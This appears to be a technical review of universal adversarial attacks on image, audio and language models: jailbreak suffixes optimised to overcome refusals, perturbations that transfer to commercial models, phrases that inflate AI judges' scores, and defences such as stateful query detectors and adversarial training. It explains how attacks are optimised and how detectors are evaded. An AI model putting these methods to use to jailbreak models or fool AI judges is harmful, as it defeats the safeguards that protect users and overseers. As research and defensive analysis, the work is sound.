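*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents UnivIntruder, a universal attack that needs only the name of the target class, such as "cat". Its single surrogate, CLIP, has both an image encoder and a text encoder, so the attacker can compare an altered photograph directly with that word.

The attack compares changes in features instead of the features themselves. It calculates how the perturbation moves the photograph's features,

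E_I(x + δ) − E_I(x),

and how the features of the text move when the name of the photograph's own class is replaced with the target's name,

E_T(target) − E_T(original class).

It then adjusts δ so that the two movements point in the same direction and away from the directions of the other classes. Subtracting the clean photograph's features removes most of what is specific to that photograph, so the attacker can use public pictures unlike the ones the victim will receive. Randomly changing scale, rotation and position serves the same purpose as M-Attack's random crops.

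Xu and colleagues built perturbations without querying the target systems and report success rates of up to 85% on ImageNet classifiers, 84% on image search engines such as Google's and Baidu's, and 80% on GPT-4 and Claude-3.5. Lu and colleagues tested the same method and found much lower success rates on unseen images: 17.9% on GPT-4o, 21.1% on Gemini-2.0 and 10.9% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The choice of target explains part of this difference. The word "cat" doesn't describe the sofa or the window in a particular photograph of a cat, so a caption that mentions only a cat may score poorly against a caption of the whole scene. Lu and colleagues give this explanation, but it can't account for the whole difference, because only 14.1% of GPT-4o's captions matched even one of the three keywords. If the perturbation had conveyed the main object 80% of the time, that rate should have been far higher.

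Xu and colleagues also report maximum figures ("up to"), and they assume that the attacker knows all the labels the victim model can choose from. A chat model describing a picture in its own words has no such list. Their method may work better when the model must choose among known classes, where it can also be the first step of a query attack. They report that starting from the universal perturbation reduces queries by nearly 80%.

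*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) also uses CLIP-type surrogates, but many more of them. In the untargeted version, the attacker makes each altered photograph's features as different as possible from the original's, while in the targeted version the attacker makes them as similar as possible to those of a chosen description. The bound, ε = 12/255, is slightly tighter than Lu and colleagues'.

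The attacker has a pool of 16, 32 or 64 encoders but computes gradients on only a quarter of them at each step. The choice depends on a score for each encoder i,

Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where Rᵢ is a running measure of how well encoder i still resists the perturbation, nᵢ is the number of times the attack has used this encoder, and n is the total number of choices so far. The encoders with the highest scores are the ones that still resist or that the attack has rarely used. This is a standard rule for gamblers choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts.

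Huang and colleagues found that with a larger pool of surrogates, perturbations transferred better to other CLIP encoders and to multimodal models that captioned images or answered questions about them. The pool's size and variety seem to matter more to the attack's success than the rule for choosing surrogates from it, which suggests that Lu and colleagues' attack might also improve with more surrogates. Lu and colleagues point out that X-Transfer's targeted perturbations cover only ten fixed descriptions, whereas their own attack accepts any image as a target.

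### What does a new target cost?

Lu and colleagues' perturbation works on new photographs, but only for the target it was optimised for. To change the target from a cat to a dog, an attacker has to run the optimisation again.

Their pseudocode updates δ once for every combination of photograph and target crop. With 20 photographs and four crops, each of the 300 rounds contains 80 updates, or 24,000 in all. M-Attack makes 300 updates for a single photograph, so one universal perturbation takes about as much computation as 80 per-input ones. Allowing for the different success rates on GPT-4o, the universal attack becomes cheaper after

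80 × (91.2 / 61.7) ≈ 118 photographs.

Learning the starting point takes another 125 × 16 × 5 = 10,000 rounds. Spread over 100 targets, they raise the break-even point to about 160 photographs. Fifty rounds from the learned start did slightly better on GPT-4o than 300 rounds from zero. This saves 250 rounds per target, so if the starting point works equally well on new targets, the savings make up for the initial 10,000 rounds after 40 targets.

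At the speeds Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured for M-Attack and FOA-Attack, 80 per-input perturbations take between 1.5 and 4.3 hours of GPU time. A universal perturbation that took the same GPU time would cost about $3 to $8.50 per target at $2 an hour. M-Attack would need 187 hours to make a separate perturbation for each of 10,000 photographs. A finished universal perturbation can also be added quickly enough for live video.

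A universal perturbation saves no optimisation when an attacker wants a different target for each photograph, because each target needs its own perturbation. A generator such as *AnyAttack* avoids a new optimisation for each target, but so far it has been much less effective. *AnyAttack* reports tests on five open models: CLIP, BLIP, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. In Lu and colleagues' test on commercial models, it succeeded on between 5.3% and 6.4% of unseen images, not far above the 3% for perturbations optimised for one photograph and added to another.

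### Newer models and longer conversations

Per-input attacks such as IAU-FOA still work on later commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Universal perturbations also rely on the victim's encoder being similar to open ones, so they would probably have some effect on these models too. The size of that effect is hard to predict, because even per-input attacks transfer unevenly to new models, and a universal perturbation can't be tailored to each input.

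A user may also upload several pictures at once, only one of which the attacker controls. According to *LAMP*, conventional universal attacks fail here because they are designed for cases where every picture carries the perturbation. *LAMP* instead trains the perturbation to influence how the model processes the clean pictures uploaded with it. The attacker trains it on a public pretrained model, without knowing which model the victim will use.

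Making a model misdescribe a picture is still easier than jailbreaking it. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the poor transfer of earlier image jailbreaks to overfitting on a single surrogate model, and proposes a method to reduce that overfitting.

### Universal perturbations in sound

Some multimodal models accept speech, and an attacker can add a faint sound to a recording just as they can add a pattern to a photograph. Computing a separate sound for every clip is impractical at large scale, according to *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025). For live speech, the attacker would also have to compute the sound before knowing what the speaker will say, so it would have to be universal.

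This work also introduces selective universal attacks, in which the perturbation is meant to affect the model only if the speech meets some condition, such as being in a certain language or coming from a speaker of a certain gender. A developer who tests a few recordings could miss the attack if none of them meet the condition.

*Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) applies the idea behind the image attacks to Qwen2-Audio, an open model that uses the speech encoder Whisper. The attacker optimises one perturbation on the encoder alone to make the model produce a chosen response. The study tests the perturbation on speakers who weren't in the training recordings, on American, British and Australian accents, and on one-second commands, which leave very little time for it to work. It also tests random noise to check that the model doesn't produce the response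 by chance. Because the attacker has the victim's own encoder, the study tests whether the perturbation is universal, not whether it transfers to an unknown commercial model.

*AudioJailbreak* (2025) tested audio jailbreaks on open models and found that, here too, universal perturbations generally did worse than ones made for each recording. On Qwen-Audio, however, the universal perturbation succeeded 90.0% of the time and the per-input ones 82.5%, or 100% and 87.5% by a second measure. The study's explanation is that optimising over many recordings makes a perturbation less sensitive to randomness in the model's answers.

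## Can one piece of text work across prompts and language models?

An attacker can add the same short text to many different prompts, and it often works on prompts that weren't used to find it. It works less reliably on another company's model. Researchers use "universal" both for text that works across prompts and for text that works across models, which explains part of their disagreement about whether universal text attacks exist.

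### One trigger for a whole dataset

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, adapted universal perturbations to text. They looked for a trigger s, a fixed sequence of tokens that pushes a model f towards a chosen answer y′ whatever text t it accompanies:

minimise the average of L(f(s + t), y′) over all texts t in a dataset,

where s + t means the trigger followed by the text. The search begins with a repeated filler word. It then averages the gradient over a batch of texts, uses the average to shortlist replacement tokens, and keeps the replacements that lower the loss most.

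Adding one word to film reviews reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 46%. Adding three words reduced it to 29.1%, and adding ten reduced it to 13%. Wallace and colleagues had excluded opinion words such as "amazing", so the added words did not simply change what the review said.

Other triggers worked even better on models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Adding a single negative word to the second sentence made the models classify almost every true inference as a contradiction. Wallace and colleagues found such words using two models and tried them on a third, whose accuracy on true inferences fell from 90.9% to about 1% or less. The triggers matched known biases in the training data, where negative words often appeared in contradictions. Any model trained on that data can learn the same shortcut and be fooled by the same word.

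Triggers transferred much less consistently when they had to make a model give a chosen false answer to a question about a paragraph. One trigger for "who" questions succeeded 48.3% of the time on the model used to find it, but between 4.2% and 21.9% on three others. A trigger for "why" questions succeeded 31.6% of the time on the original model and 49.7% on one of the others.

### Many prompts and several models

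Chat models pose a different problem, because their developers train them to refuse harmful requests. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, looked for one suffix s that would overcome refusals on many prompts and several open models at once:

minimise Σₘ Σⱼ −log pₘ(yⱼ | xⱼ + s).

Here xⱼ is a harmful request, yⱼ is the opening of an answer that agrees to it, and pₘ is the probability that model m gives to that opening. The objective covers only the first few words because a model that begins by agreeing usually goes on to answer. The attacker minimises the objective with greedy coordinate gradient. They limit each gradient to a length of 1 so that no single prompt dominates, then add up the gradients from all prompts and models and use the sum to shortlist tokens.

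An attacker can add gradients from different models only if the models share a vocabulary, because each component has to refer to the same token in every model. But the finished suffix is ordinary text, so the attacker can send it to a model with any vocabulary.

Zou and colleagues began with a single prompt and added the next one only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. This gave better results than using all 25 prompts from the start. Early on, different tokens probably work best for different prompts, so the token swap with the best total score across prompts may not help much with any of them. A suffix that already overcomes one refusal is a better starting point for overcoming another.

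With 25 prompts and one model, each step needs at most 25 times as many loss calculations as an attack on a single prompt. If both attacks succeed equally often, the shared suffix takes less computation in total once it is used on more than 25 prompts, and possibly sooner. On Llama-2, an open model from Meta, the shared suffix succeeded more often. Suffixes optimised for individual prompts worked on 56% of them, while one shared suffix worked on 88% of its 25 training prompts and 84% of 100 new ones. The sets of prompts differed, but the gap is large. Universal image perturbations, by contrast, usually do worse than per-input ones. A likely reason is that a suffix has to overcome much the same obstacle on every harmful prompt, the model's tendency to refuse, whereas an image perturbation has to overcome the different content of each photograph.

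### The transfer record of 2023

Zou and colleagues tested their suffixes on five commercial models, all long since replaced, with 388 harmful requests that had not been part of the optimisation. The surrogates, Vicuna and Guanaco, are families of open chat models. The table gives the share of requests that each model attempted to fulfil.

| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
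|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Optimised on Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row contains the highest rates, but it counts a request as successful if any of four suffixes worked, including one made by joining the other three. No single suffix worked on as many as half of the requests to GPT-4, Claude or PaLM-2. The scoring was also lenient for PaLM-2, because Zou and colleagues drew eight answers to each request and counted a success if any one was harmful.

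Longer optimisation didn't always help. In one run, success on commercial models rose during the first half and then declined, although the loss on the surrogates kept falling. The suffix had begun to overfit to the surrogates, as image perturbations do. Joining three suffixes raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 to 79.6%, but GPT-4 more often responded to the long suffix with a request for clarification.

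### Is the text really universal?

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024) tested transfer among 13 open models and found it inconsistent. The results depended heavily on the models' safety training. Some models had learned by imitating examples of good answers (fine-tuning), and others from comparisons between better and worse answers (preference optimisation). The models trained with preference optimisation were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with triggers optimised directly on them.

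That last finding is hard to reconcile with the 84% that Zou and colleagues reported for Llama-2, which Meta also trained on human preferences. Differences in the prompts, the search or the standard for a harmful answer could each contribute to the gap. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to fulfil the request as a success.

Results from a later attack weaken the conclusion that such training prevents transfer. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2025) reports success rates of 76% on GPT-4o, 66% on o3-mini, 48% on o1-preview and 90% on DeepSeek's reasoning model. The attack used neither token probabilities nor a large number of queries. Its success rate fell to 25% against Circuit Breaker, a defence for open models. Greedy coordinate gradient reached only 2.5% against the same defence, even with full access to the weights. Newer models have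 replaced the commercial ones in this test as well, so the rates don't show how well the attack would work today.

These studies are compatible if universality is a matter of degree. The 2024 study shows that a trigger that works on one model may have no effect on another, and the 2025 results show that a stronger search can find text that works on several heavily trained models. Neither set of findings supports the existence of a suffix that works on every model.

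### What a successful suffix does inside the model

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this variation using four open models. They optimised 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions, starting from different random numbers, and then tried every suffix on the 99 questions it was not made for. This gave 990,000 results per model.

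Their explanation relies on the refusal direction, an earlier discovery about how language models represent harmful requests. A researcher records the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. The refusal direction v is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean(a_harmful) − mean(a_harmless).

Adding v to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less. Ball and colleagues measured how far a suffix moves a prompt against this direction:

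push = a(x) · v − a(x + s) · v.

The push was a strong predictor of transfer on all four models. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen 2.5, 37 on Llama 2 and 3 on Llama 3.2, with the other factors held at their averages. Similarity in meaning between the original question and the new one accounted for less than 5% of the variation on every model. Some suffixes failed on their original question but worked on others. These results support the idea that a suffix works across prompts because it acts on refusal in general.

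After controlling for the other factors, Ball and colleagues also found that questions that activated the refusal direction more strongly were harder to jailbreak on three of the four models.

Most suffixes are far from universal. In a smaller test on Llama 3.2 with 20 questions, suffixes optimised the usual way, each for a single question, succeeded in only about 1.4% of the combinations of suffix and question. Zou and colleagues achieved high success rates on new prompts by optimising over 25 prompts together.

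Suffixes also transferred better from Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama 3.2. A suffix that is just strong enough for an easy model may be too weak for a harder one. Attackers who choose surrogates only because they are easy to break may therefore get suffixes that don't transfer.

### Why do some models share a weakness?

Zou and colleagues suggest that their suffixes worked well on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. In a further test, suffixes they optimised on models trained with Claude's answers transferred better on average than suffixes from their other surrogates. A model trained on a commercial model's answers may come to respond to odd text in some of the same ways.

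But shared answers can't explain the whole pattern. PaLM-2 was about as vulnerable to the Vicuna suffixes as GPT-4, though partly because it had eight chances to fail. Adding Guanaco as a surrogate raised the attack's success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but slightly lowered it on GPT-4. A more varied set of surrogates seems to help by itself, as it does with images.

Models built on the same language model also tend to share weaknesses. Gupta and colleagues tested text suffixes on multimodal models, and the suffixes seemed to transfer better when the surrogate and the victim contained language models from the same family. The choice of image encoder made little or no difference, as expected, since the test used no images. Text avoids the mismatch between internal representations that affects image jailbreaks.

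Another proposal is that a model may process a gibberish trigger as if it were a meaningful prompt. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) examined triggers for GPT-2 and found that they lay close, in the model's internal representation, to the kind of text they were meant to produce. If the proposal is right, a trigger should transfer only to models that assign it a similar meaning. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and calls transfer an open problem.

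A suffix can also fail without reaching the model. Text made by choosing tokens freely is usually ungrammatical, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple rules can easily detect it. One common measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)).

Perplexity is low when a language model can easily predict each token from the earlier ones, and very high for a string of unrelated words. If a service rejected high-perplexity text, a suffix with high perplexity would appear not to transfer, even if the model behind the filter were vulnerable to it.

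Researchers responded by searching for more natural triggers, and *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced some that looked natural to people and still fooled classifiers. Fixed framings in ordinary language can also carry over between chat models without anyone computing a gradient.

### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Some of the most readable triggers come from *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers looked for sentences that could follow any mathematics problem without changing its meaning but would make a reasoning model answer wrongly. Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, so they searched on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model that answers without long reasoning, and then tried the sentences they found on DeepSeek R1, the same company's reasoning model.

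The search used no gradients. GPT-4o proposed an addition to a problem and checked that the problem itself hadn't changed. DeepSeek V3 answered the extended problem, and a third model compared the answer with the correct one. If the answer was right, GPT-4o tried again, up to 20 times.

Rajeev and colleagues began with 2,000 problems and dropped 382 that DeepSeek V3 already got wrong. The search found a successful change for 574 of the remaining 1,618, or 35%. When they gave these 574 altered problems to R1, it answered 114 wrongly, a transfer rate of about 20%.

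In a manual check of the 114 problems, only 60% still had their original meaning, and R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those. That leaves about 55 genuine successes, so the true transfer rate was closer to 10%.

From these, the researchers picked three additions that didn't depend on the problem: general advice about saving money, a remark about how much cats sleep, and a question suggesting a particular number as the answer. They tested the three on 225 new problems, using R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's answers. The table shows how many times more often the models answered wrongly with an addition than without one.

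| Addition | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about saving | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Remark about cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Suggested number | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The rows are correct only if the results list the triggers in the same order as the paper's examples. If they do, the remark about cats had no effect on R1, although according to the paper's abstract it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

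The best-known result comes from the bottom row. The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* described R1's rise from 1.5% to 4.5% as a threefold jump in errors. But three triggers give the model three chances to make a mistake. If R1 answers wrongly 1.5% of the time, three independent attempts at the unaltered problem would include at least one error 4.4% of the time. The same calculation gives 8.2% for the smaller model, slightly more than the 8.0% measured with the triggers. Errors tend to cluster on hard problems, so the real figures would be lower, and the triggers may well have had some effect. A fair test would compare the three triggers with three attempts at the unaltered problem.

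A single trigger also has a small effect in absolute terms. An error rate of 1.5% on 225 problems is three or four errors, so doubling it adds only three or four more.

The triggers had a clearer effect on the length of the answers. R1's answers more than doubled in length in 16.2% of cases, compared with 9.9% for OpenAI's o1 and 6.0% for o3-mini. In one example, R1 used 2,346 tokens on a geometry problem and answered 61. With a suggested answer of 175 added to the problem, it used 16,420 tokens and eventually answered 175. The length of a reasoning model's answer varies between attempts at the same problem, so these rates would be easier to interpret alongside the same measurement for repeated attempts at unaltered problems.

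SafetyNews, a New Zealand trade publication, reports that the later conference version of the study covered more models, including Qwen 3 and Phi-4, and found that wrong answers increased by up to 700%. The increase varied by model, and one this large is easier to reach when the initial rate of wrong answers is low.

Newer commercial models seem harder to distract. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the wording or presentation of mathematics problems in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its performance on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while some open models fell to zero on particular alterations. The benchmark tests a related weakness, because it changes the problem's form, whereas the triggers add an irrelevant sentence.

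### Phrases that raise a judge's score

Companies and researchers use language models as judges to mark exams, compare chatbots and grade answers during training. The attacker in this case writes the text that the judge will mark. Raina (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for a short phrase p that would raise the score of any text x it was added to. The aim can be written as

maximise the average of score(x + p) over texts x.

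The attacker uses a surrogate judge model to find a phrase, then adds it to texts that an unknown judge model will score. Some of these unknown models gave the maximum score to texts containing the phrase, regardless of their quality.

The attack worked much better when the judge scored each text than when it chose the better of two. To fool a scoring judge, the attack only has to produce a high score, which is the same output every time. When the judge compares two texts, the output the attack needs depends on whether the attacked text comes first or second, so it is harder for a fixed phrase to work.

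Some judges can be fooled without an optimised phrase. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges with nearly empty answers, which it calls "master keys", and measured how often they marked these as correct. It also presents judges trained to be more resistant. The largest, Master-RM-32B, agreed with the known correct verdicts 95.15% of the time on one public benchmark and 86.80% on another, better than GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. A judge could therefore resist these answers and still mark ordinary ones well.

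*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), an overview of the field, describes one proposed cause of such failures, which is that a judge may solve the question itself instead of assessing the answer it was given. Larger models apparently do this more. If that is right, a more capable model isn't automatically a safer judge.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested ten judge models with 15 attacks and eight defences and found no model family that resisted every attack. However, standard attacks had limited success against PAI-Judge, a judging service already in use. Attack success rates measured on a model on its own may therefore overstate the risk to a complete service.

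*FlipJev* (2026) tested transfer between tasks on one decision model, which reads a document and answers whatever question the user attaches to it. It found a universal suffix for each of nine datasets using only the model's outputs, then tried each suffix on 20 documents from each of the other eight. The suffixes changed 18% of the decisions on average, even though each had been found using different documents and a different question.

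Some suffixes carried over much better than that. One found using scientific papers and a question about computer science also changed the decision on 45% of documents from the European Court of Human Rights. Another was found using a collection of AI agents' action records. On a second collection with the same questions, it lowered the model's scores by 0.38, as much as the suffix optimised for that collection did.

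These results concern a single model, so they don't show that the suffixes would work on another company's model. But many applications can put different questions to the same model. An attacker could buy access to one application, find a suffix there and use it against another application they had never queried.

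## What can providers do, and how should robustness be measured?

An attacker who optimises an input by querying the model leaves a long record on the provider's servers, but one who transfers an attack from a surrogate model may send only a single picture or prompt. A defence that stops one may have no effect on the other.

| Attack | What the provider receives | Defences that can act on it |
|---|---|---|
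| Per-input, optimised by queries | Tens to thousands of near-identical inputs | Detecting the run of queries, adding noise to inputs, altering the returned scores |
| Per-input, transferred | One finished input | Processing the input, training on adversarial examples |
| Universal, transferred and reused | Many different inputs with the same perturbation | Processing, training, recognising the perturbation |

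### Detectors that remember earlier queries

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed storing each user's recent queries and checking whether a new one is suspiciously close to them. A small network converts each image into 256 numbers. It is trained to give similar numbers to altered copies of the same image and dissimilar numbers to different images. The detector averages the distances from the new query to the 50 nearest stored queries and raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training images would trigger an alarm.

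Chen and colleagues tested their detector against two targeted, label-only attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The attack by Ilyas and colleagues triggered 6,377 alarms in about 325,200 queries. Boundary Attack, a forerunner of HopSkipJump, triggered 288 in about 14,720. Both attacks triggered one alarm every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate because the detector needs 50 earlier queries to raise an alarm and clears its memory after each one. If every alarm closes an account, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts for one image. Chen and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector, but their best attempt still triggered 97 alarms per image. They estimated that avoiding every alarm would raise the cost of one adversarial image from about $20 to $1,500.

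Clearing the memory after each alarm makes sense only if closing the account stops the attacker. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that this detector flagged less than 2% of an attack's queries. An attacker who continued from new accounts succeeded in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the attack. Their own detector, also called Blacklight, compares each query with all recent queries, regardless of account, and rejects any it flags.

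Comparing whole pictures would be too slow. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet photograph with a million others. Blacklight instead reduces each picture to a short fingerprint:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, in steps of 50 on the scale from 0 to 255, so that most small changes disappear.
2. Write the values out in a row and slide a window along it, one value at a time. With a window of 20 values, a 32 × 32 colour image gives 3,053 overlapping segments.
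3. Convert each segment into a number with a secure hash function, which gives the same output for the same segment but is impractical to reverse. A secret value mixed into the input stops outsiders from calculating the hashes themselves.
4. Sort the hashes and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint.
5. Flag the query if it shares more than 25 of these 50 hashes with any stored fingerprint.

Two nearly identical pictures have mostly the same segments, so they also have mostly the same top 50 hashes. If two pictures each have N segments and differ in D of them, the probability of a flag is at most

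Σₖ C(N − D, k) · C(D, 50 − k) / C(N, 50), for k from 26 to 50,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that more than half of 50 randomly drawn hashes come from the shared segments. If the pictures share only 10% of their segments, the chance is below one in a trillion. If they share 90%, about 45 of the 50 hashes should match. Li and colleagues found that the measured rates followed this bound closely.

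In tests against five attacks on four image classifiers, Blacklight detected every attack before it finished. The table gives the results for ImageNet. ECO is a score-based search that doesn't estimate gradients.

| Attack | Average queries before detection | Share of queries flagged | Median queries the attack needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECO | 2 | 99.9% | 3,066 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, with scores | 3 | 97.6% | 10,213 |
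| Ilyas and colleagues, label only | 6 | 95.2% | Over 100,000 |
| HopSkipJump | 7 | 98.3% | 12,625 |
| Boundary Attack | 48 | 94.9% | 69,509 |

When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images. The conference version of *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) also extends the method to text classification.

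Faster attacks give the detector fewer queries to examine. Li and colleagues simulated them by keeping only a few evenly spaced queries from each recorded attack on CIFAR-10. Blacklight detected 89% to 100% of attacks with 50 queries each, depending on the attack method, and 31% to 100% with ten. Later attacks have avoided such detectors, and Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of theirs.

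These detectors look for runs of similar queries, which a transferred attack doesn't produce, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Reusing a universal perturbation on different photographs doesn't produce them either, because the photographs' fingerprints have little in common.

### False alarms

Ordinary users also send similar pictures, such as stills taken every few seconds by a shop's camera or several versions of one portrait. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight on a stream that mixed attacks with 5,000 unrelated images and 2,000 camera stills. On ImageNet, it detected 91% of attack queries on average, with a false-positive rate of 42%. Tuning it for accuracy reduced the false-positive rate to zero but also lowered the detection rate to 54%.

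Lee and colleagues define the false-positive rate here as the share of flagged queries that were innocent, not the share of innocent queries that Blacklight flagged. Their definition of the detection rate can't be right, because it would make the two rates add up to 100%. The exact size of the problem is therefore uncertain, but the camera stills clearly caused most of the false alarms. In another test, Blacklight flagged every sequence of similar but harmless images.

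Their remedy is to check how the model's answers change over a suspicious sequence. An attacker chooses each query in light of earlier answers, so the probability of the original class tends to drift. For camera stills, it should fluctuate without a trend. Lee and colleagues take the series of n probabilities and apply the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test based on

Q = n(n + 2) · Σₖ ρₖ² / (n − k),

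where ρₖ is the correlation between the series and a copy of itself shifted by k places. The detector raises an alarm if a series without such correlations would give so large a Q less than 2.5% of the time. On ImageNet, this raised the average detection rate to 100% and lowered the false-positive rate to 6%. It flagged none of the harmless sequences in the other test, which included successive camera stills. A camera filming a sunset might still cause false alarms, because the model's probabilities could drift as the light fades.

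The detector needs at least 15 similar queries to flag an attack, and it identified ImageNet attacks within about 45 queries on average. Liu and colleagues' attack on commercial labelling services typically needed about half that average, so it could often finish before the detector caught it.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks stateful detectors can catch at a given false-positive rate. Even a rate of 0.1% flags 10,000 innocent images a day on a service that receives ten million, and a customer who sends 1,000 images a day has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm each day. A false alarm is a small nuisance if the service only rejects the image, as Blacklight does, but a serious problem if it closes the customer's account.

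### Processing a single submission

A provider can alter every image before passing it to the model, hoping to damage the perturbation more than the picture. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested this defence on 50 images from their attack, VISTA.

| Processing | Attack success on GPT-5 | Attack success on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 96% | 90% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 90% | 94% |
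| JPEG, quality 70 | 92% | 92% |
| Resizing to 512 × 512 | 96% | 92% |
| Resizing to 768 × 768 | 94% | 90% |
| Gaussian noise | 68% | 68% |
| Median filter | 64% | 78% |
| Pixel averaging | 56% | 62% |

JPEG compression and resizing hardly helped against the attack. Resizing was a weak test, because the attack images were 224 × 224 pixels and enlarging them discards almost no information. The attack probably survives JPEG compression because it relies on coarse patterns, as transferred attacks tend to. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and pixel averaging replaces it with the mean. Both remove sharp local changes more thoroughly than JPEG compression at these settings.

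With 50 images, the 95% confidence interval for the 56% success rate under pixel averaging is about 42% to 69%. The fall from 94% is therefore real, but the sample is too small to establish whether averaging works better than noise or median filtering. All three defences look stronger if success requires a description to contain all three target keywords. The share of GPT-5's descriptions that did so fell from 24% without processing to between 6% and 10% with any of the defences.

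The table doesn't show how the filters affect ordinary pictures. Averaging neighbouring pixels blurs small print, and customers send receipts, screenshots and medical scans in which small details matter. A provider would have to measure this loss of detail before choosing a filter. The attack images weren't designed to survive filtering, so the results may overstate how well the filters would work against an attacker who expects them.

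Commercial services already process images in ways that outsiders can't fully observe. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy uploaded 100 adversarial images by hand to the ordinary web versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini and report that 92% succeeded. In their main test, the average success rate on the same three models was 79%. They don't explain how they selected the 100 images, so the higher rate may reflect the selection. The result still shows that the services' processing didn't block most of these images.

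### Training the model

Unlike processing, adversarial training changes the model itself. Chen and colleagues combined their detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples computed on several other models. They then attacked the trained classifier with examples from a surrogate that was not used in the training.

| | Ordinary training | Ensemble adversarial training |
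|---|---|---|
| Errors on unaltered images | 7.8% | 14.6% |
| One-step gradient attack, untargeted | 73.8% | 14.4% |
| Stronger optimised attack, untargeted | 59.1% | 16.4% |
| Stronger optimised attack, targeted | 18.8% | 1.0% |

After the training, the untargeted attacks caused few errors beyond those the classifier already made, but the classifier mislabelled an extra 68 of every 1,000 ordinary images. These extra errors would affect all customers, including on services that nobody attacks.

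Developers can also train specifically against universal perturbations, as Shafahi and colleagues proposed in *Universal Adversarial Training*. The objective is

minimise over w the maximum over δ of (1/N) · Σᵢ L_w(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ),

where w stands for the model's weights and a single δ, limited by ε, applies to every training image. Developers can alternate between one step that improves δ and one that improves w. This takes much less computation than per-input adversarial training, which may need ten gradient steps to build new perturbations for every batch of images. However, a model that resists shared perturbations may still fail against one made for a particular photograph.

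### Recognising a reused perturbation

Reuse makes a universal perturbation cheap but also gives the provider something to recognise. If the provider knows δ, it can measure how much of the pattern an image z contains:

score = Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) · δᵢ / Σᵢ δᵢ²,

where z̄ is the image's average pixel value. An ordinary photograph should score near 0 and one with the perturbation near 1. Suppose that δ changes every value by 16 levels and that the values in a photograph typically differ from their average by 60. If the 150,528 values were independent, scores for ordinary photographs would vary by only about 0.01. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the real variation is larger. But even if a photograph contained only 1,000 independent values, it would be about 0.12, still small compared with the difference between 0 and 1.

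The provider could also estimate an unknown δ by averaging images from reported cases. Averaging 1,000 different photographs that carry the same perturbation reduces the variation from the photographs to about two pixel levels, while the perturbation remains at up to 16. The provider would have to subtract the average of ordinary photographs and correct for cropping and resizing. Checking images against the estimate would probably cause some false alarms, since a perturbation that suggests a dog may partly match a real picture of a dog. For a text suffix, searching for the exact string may be enough.

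Recognising a known perturbation doesn't help against a new one, and making a new one with Lu and colleagues' method costs only a few dollars of GPU time. Recognition therefore raises the attacker's costs mainly by limiting how often each perturbation works.

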